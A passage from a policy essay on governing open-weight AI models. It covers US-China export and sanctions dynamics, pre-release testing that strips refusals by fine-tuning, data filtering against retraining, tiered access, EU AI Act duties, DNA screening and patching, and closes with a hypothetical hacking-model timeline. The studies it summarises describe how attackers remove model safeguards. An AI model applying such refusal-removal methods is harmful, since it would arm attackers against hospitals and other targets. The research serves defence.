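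China has used this export list against Washington before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. China could use the 2026 draft in a similar way, since officials can end automatic licensing. So far they have let releases continue.

### Disagreement in Washington

American policy looks less deliberate. Uren thought in July that the administration had settled its internal debate and would act against Chinese companies. It has listed none in the four months since, which suggests that the debate wasn't settled. Uren cites an Axios source who says that leading AI companies or their allies ask the administration every three to five months to ban open models. The companies that signed July's letter want the opposite. Many American businesses already use Chinese models, and the three most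 used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

The government has also acted inconsistently. A federal website was using that Alibaba model even though the FBI had accused its developer of copying Anthropic's technology. The Republican chairmen of two House committees are investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, while the administration is considering asking those companies only for a notice on a website.

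Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the same divided government wrote a demanding rule on renting chips in November. Chips may be easier to regulate because a rule can fall mainly on data centres abroad, whereas a ban on Chinese models would hit American businesses directly. Fear of retaliation probably also contributes, if Reuters' sources are right.

Self-interest seems to best explain China's conduct, while a mixture of disagreement and self-interest seems to best explain America's. A trade truce may have spared Moonshot and others from sanctions, but there is little sign that either government holds back its own open models because the other does.

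### The September dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk directly about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether it took place or what it produced, so the dialogue is not yet evidence of an agreement on open weights.

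Three weeks after the September announcement, China's commerce ministry said it wanted to cooperate with all countries against the risks of AI spreading and escaping control (谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). It also promised easier technology exports among members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. This promise gives other countries a reason to join a body that China hosts, but it has no obvious connection to American restraint.

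The dialogue could still help with the missing limit. Officials could, for instance, agree on a common test for hacking ability that each government could apply to its own developers. An incident channel could help the two governments tell an attack by a state from one by criminals using that state's open model. Either result would move the two countries towards an open agreement.

### What would tell the explanations apart

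Washington's inaction against Chinese developers is weak evidence of a bargain over weights, because inaction is likely under every explanation. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a bargain. They also think the chance that Washington would leave the developers unpunished is 90 percent if there is a bargain and 60 percent if there isn't. Seeing no punishment should raise their estimate of a bargain only to about 27 percent.

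A conditional response would be much more informative. For example, the Commerce Department might put Moonshot on the Entity List, and Beijing might then stop issuing automatic licences for open releases until Washington reversed the listing. If this had a 60 percent chance under a bargain over weights and a 10 percent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the same person's belief in such a bargain from 27 to 69 percent. Retaliation with rare earths would be much weaker evidence, because it would also be likely under a trade truce.

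The reverse case would also help show whether the two countries have a bargain over weights. If they do, and an American company published a model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos, we would expect Beijing to relax its limits on Chinese hacking models soon afterward.

If the main cause is self-interest, China should stay open while its models trail and become stricter if they take the lead, whatever Washington does. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer in late 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now" to get people to use the company's models, which leaves room for a change later. If the main cause is disagreement, American policy should shift with scandals, elections and changes of staff. The disclosure plan fits this explanation reasonably well, since it emerged while a scandal at Nvidia was renewing calls in Washington for a tougher line on China.

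Once China's rules are final, outsiders can also measure how long after announcing a large model Chinese developers release its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. If later releases usually took about as long, but took months when the United States had just imposed sanctions, that would be good evidence that the Chinese government's conduct depended on the US government's.

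## Which controls still make sense once some spread is accepted

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to hold back its own open models for the other's sake, so each has to plan for dangerous models that someone will publish anyway. A government can still accept this spread conditionally. It could let most open releases go ahead, make developers test the riskiest ones first, pay for defences that work whoever has the model, and say in advance what would make it change this policy. Some controls stop working sooner than others. Restricting who may download a model helps only until someone publishes an equivalent, but it remains just as useful after that to restrict who may buy dangerous DNA.

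### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers usually test an open-weight model in the form they plan to release. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a test of four models on 254 malicious tasks. Kimi K3 refused 57.5 percent of them and GLM-5.2 refused 62.2 percent. These figures indicate how often the models would refuse an unskilled user at release. They are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because people can remove a model's refusals. They also depend on the requests, since K3 never refused when the British and American institutes asked it to develop attacks.

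OpenAI ran a harsher test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe modifying the model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking.

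According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. In the hacking tests, neither the original nor the modified model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field,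 and the company published the original.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring if o3 itself could help amateurs make biological weapons, a possibility put at perhaps 35 percent in the 2025 forum post. The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival models and so may have underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The researchers also want developers to consider a model's absolute risk, because small marginal risks accumulate.

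Such results go out of date quickly. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete a whole attack on a different simulated network.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have had published tests of this kind before release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Researchers also have not agreed on how to do the tests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it remains unclear how to estimate a modified model's worst behaviour rigorously.

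A useful first step would be for developers to say which attackers their tests assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that testers should describe these attackers in more detail, so that outsiders can check their assumptions and compare results. A test based on a novice with a laptop may miss what a well-funded group could do. It may even underestimate the novice, who can download a version of the model that a more skilled person has already modified.

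Testing a model for dangerous capabilities stops an attacker only if a bad result leads someone to withhold the weights and the attacker has no substitute. Defenders can also use the results to prepare for what attackers will be able to do, even when substitutes are widely available.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether this protection would survive hostile modification. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless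 ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks each took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. They think the real obstacle for an attacker would be finding good training material. The fairly harmless research dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. That would deter most opportunistic attackers, but if one sophisticated group retrains a filtered model and posts the result, anyone can use it.

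The experiment has other limits:

- **Supplied information.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, such as a scientific paper. An additional safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information.
- **Size.** The models were small and weak compared with those that worry governments. Larger models might work out more of what is missing from the text that remains.
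- **What the tests measured.** Multiple-choice questions about biology stood in for the ability to build a weapon.

Careless filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues still found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. A model can presumably learn a lot from the remaining half.

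Newer research suggests that developers could do more than filter dangerous material out of the training text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training text, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with roughly a billion weights, undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, compared with 100,000 after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold for the smallest model to twentyfold for the largest.

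Two million tokens is only about twenty books, far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. This is probably because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which is easier to relearn than answering hard questions. On medical questions, their model's lead over one trained with more precise filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Both methods make misuse slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

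Filtering looks much less promising for hacking, since a model has to recognise an attack to help stop it. Moonshot's attempt lowered its model's score on an internal hacking test by less than ten points. Virology is easier to separate from what most users need, though medical researchers would lose something.

Developers don't yet routinely filter out dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam's developers removed personal data and sexually explicit material, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future models.

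### Releasing a model by degrees

A developer whose model does badly in these tests can still offer limited access to it. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes several levels of access. Most models would stay freely downloadable. Above some level of capability, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as scientists apply for access to genetic data in UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the capability levels and the tests, since no common standard exists.

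The comparison with medical data has a weakness, because one leak can make a model public for good. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, whether through carelessness, through theft or on principle. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10 percent with 100 recipients and 63 percent with 1,000. Downloads for approved researchers therefore suit small groups and models whose public release would do tolerable harm. A sandbox is safer for more dangerous models, though researchers who want to retrain a model or study its inner workings would need broad access within it.

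Degrees of release keep a model from opportunistic attackers, and from sophisticated ones who can't steal it. This protection lasts only until another developer publishes an equivalent model that anyone can download, after which requiring researchers to apply for access serves no purpose. A sensible scheme would therefore review each model's release level whenever a comparable open model appears. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of download.

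### Who decides on the day

In most countries the developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from August 2026, includes the company's own ratings of the model's chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The US government's voluntary tests were meant for closed models, so no American official had to agree with those ratings before Meta published the weights.

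The European Union has gone furthest in making rules. Its AI Act treats free and open-source models leniently at first. *Navigating the AI Act*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO, explains that developers of these models need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply information to companies that build on the models, or appoint a European representative. They must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material.

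These exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk". Under its guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, the Commission presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a month of computing on 10,000 H100 chips. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists factors it should consider, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties also apply to open-source models, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

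The threshold is low enough to matter, since the largest Chinese model used about twice that much computing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to publish a model, and although the Commission can order a company to withdraw one, that comes too late once the weights are published. The early notification is more useful because it can reach officials while they still have time to ask what the tests found.

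Foreign developers have to follow the European rules if they offer a model in Europe, even just as a download. Companies with European customers have a reason to comply, but others may not care about a fine they never have to pay. A developer may also write a licence that excludes Europeans, as Meta has done with some of its Llama models, though a criminal in Europe would ignore it. American voluntary review has even less influence over a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, and sanctions would come after the model was published.

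Either government can at least prepare for a foreign release. A gap like the 11 days between Kimi K3's announcement and the release of its weights gives a testing institute time to learn roughly what a model does and to warn hospitals and software maintainers. The institute might also persuade the developer to delay the release. Institutes could make this routine by keeping tests ready and agreeing in advance whom to warn.

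### Hosts, DNA and repairs

After an open model is released, controls can reach its users mainly through the companies that store and run it. Download sites could remove versions whose publishers advertise that they have stripped out the safeguards. Finding the rest is harder, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that these sites struggle to identify and remove models that violate site rules. At $10 a test, checking the two million models on Hugging Face would cost $20 million, so a site would do better to start with popular versions of the most capable models. Removals would inconvenience few people other than the least skilled attackers.

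A law could require cloud companies that run large models for customers to check who is using the most capable ones, keep records for investigators, and cut off customers who are plainly attacking someone. Like other controls on hosting, these duties would stop only opportunistic attackers, and only until smaller models catch up. A threshold based on capability would spare hosts from checking every customer who uses a chatbot for routine tasks such as summarising a report.

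Whoever holds the weights, governments can still require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Many ways of making a pathogen begin with an order to a company that makes DNA. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and ask a customer who orders something dangerous to show a legitimate purpose. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. In 2024 the US government made these checks a condition of buying DNA with federal research money, though an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise those rules. A condition on research grants doesn't bind private buyers, and a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another that skips the checks. A law requiring every supplier to check orders would close that gap within a country, and it could cover importers too.

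Screening orders for synthetic DNA mostly stops amateurs, who need to buy what a state laboratory could make. It works equally well whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. But AI can weaken it. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software often missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Even after updates, the software missed about 3 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Suppliers will have to keep updating their software as models improve.

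Fixing software flaws faster has the widest reach of these measures. It protects against any attacker who relies on a known flaw, including a foreign intelligence agency, no matter how many people have the model. Governments can set repair deadlines for their own agencies and for operators of essential services, and pay for repairs to software that volunteers maintain. Sophisticated attackers will still be able to use flaws that nobody else has found.

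Hugging Face's trouble with hosted models during the July break-in suggests that a government could also arrange for hospitals and utilities to have a vetted model ready before an attack, along with people who know how to run it. This wouldn't keep attackers out, but it could shorten the time they spend inside. Once good open models exist, small hospitals will mainly need people who can run them.

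Finally, governments need to hear about attacks. The European duty to report serious incidents falls on developers, which makes sense when a developer can watch its users. Victims, cloud companies and investigators would have to report attacks that use open models. Reports don't stop an attack in progress, but a government that has accepted some spread needs them to tell whether accepting it was a mistake.

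### When to stop accepting it

Tolerating the spread of open weights conditionally means being prepared to restrict them later. The US telecommunications agency NTIA took roughly this position in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act. Such a policy needs triggers, which are results or events that officials agree beforehand will lead to restrictions.

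The trigger for a restriction can be a capability. For example, a government might require developers to withhold any model that, after hostile modification, clearly raises the share of novices who complete the laboratory work in a controlled trial. Only this kind of trigger can take effect before anyone is harmed, so it suits threats from contagious diseases. The limit has to leave a margin because users find ways to improve a model after its release. If society could cope with a score of 60 on some test, and models typically gain 8 points after release, the limit should be no higher than 52. However, tests can raise false alarms, and developers may learn to train for them.

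Observed harm is harder to dispute. Someone who shares Alexander's expectation that hacking will get worse gradually could wait to restrict open models until, for example, a certain number of hospitals have lost their systems to attackers using them. But this evidence arrives late. If investigations and new rules take six months and leading developers publish a model every two months, three more models will be out by the time the restrictions begin.

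Officials could also base their tolerance of open models on how well defences are working. They might accept open hacking models as long as most hospitals install urgent fixes within a month, and accept somewhat better biology models as long as DNA suppliers catch nearly all the dangerous test orders that inspectors place. If the defences fall below that standard, the case for tolerance has weakened even if nobody has been hurt yet. This kind of trigger also gives companies that want to publish their models a reason to help improve the defences. Its weakness is that a government can miss its own targets and then blame the models.

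Nobody can recall published copies, so any trigger affects only future models. A government therefore has to set the trigger according to what it could accept permanently, and it needs the legal power to act in time. China's proposed licences would give its government that power over Chinese developers, but the US government has no equivalent.

### A hacking model from January to January

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first that can reliably break into small companies' networks. Its developer lets only selected defenders use it. An open-weight model will match it in July. Nobody knows that date yet, but officials can guess from past lags that they have four to eight months.

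The defenders find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Maintainers repair 100 a month, and organisations take an average of four months to install each repair, roughly what the European survey of IT companies suggested. By July, maintainers will have repaired 600 flaws. If installation times are exponentially distributed, a typical organisation will have installed about 290 of those repairs. The roughly 310 repaired flaws still open on its systems are especially dangerous, because attackers can study the published fixes.

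| Change | Repairs a typical organisation has installed when the open model appears |
|---|---|
| None | 290 |
| Organisations install repairs twice as fast | 410 |
| The open release comes three months later | 540 |
| Maintainers repair flaws twice as fast | 560 |

In this example, doubling the speed of repair does slightly more good than delaying the model by three months, and it doesn't require a foreign developer's cooperation.

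In June the open model's developer tests a modified version, which breaks into the practice networks in three of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the best existing open model. Filtering the training data would have made little difference. If the developer is European, the Commission already knows about the model and can ask for these results. If it is Chinese, and the proposed rules are in force and cover the model, Beijing can delay the licence. If it is American, the company decides alone. It announces the model, gives testing institutes two weeks with it, and publishes the weights in July.

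For the first few months, the model needs a rack of expensive chips. Cloud companies check their customers, which keeps out some criminals and leads others to look for a provider with weaker checks. Foreign intelligence agencies run the model on their own machines. Hospitals call on the emergency teams that the government set up in the spring. By the following January, a smaller model that is about as capable runs on a home computer, so checking cloud customers no longer achieves much.

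Suppose the government had also announced that if fewer than half of hospitals had installed the most urgent repairs by October, American developers would have to keep their next hacking models hosted instead of releasing the weights. By October, only 40 percent of hospitals have installed them. If Congress has authorized the requirement, an American company that had planned to publish a better model in December must now wait until the figure passes half. If a foreign company publishes a similar model in March, hospitals will have gained three months to prepare. They will still need defences against the July model for as long as anyone keeps a copy.
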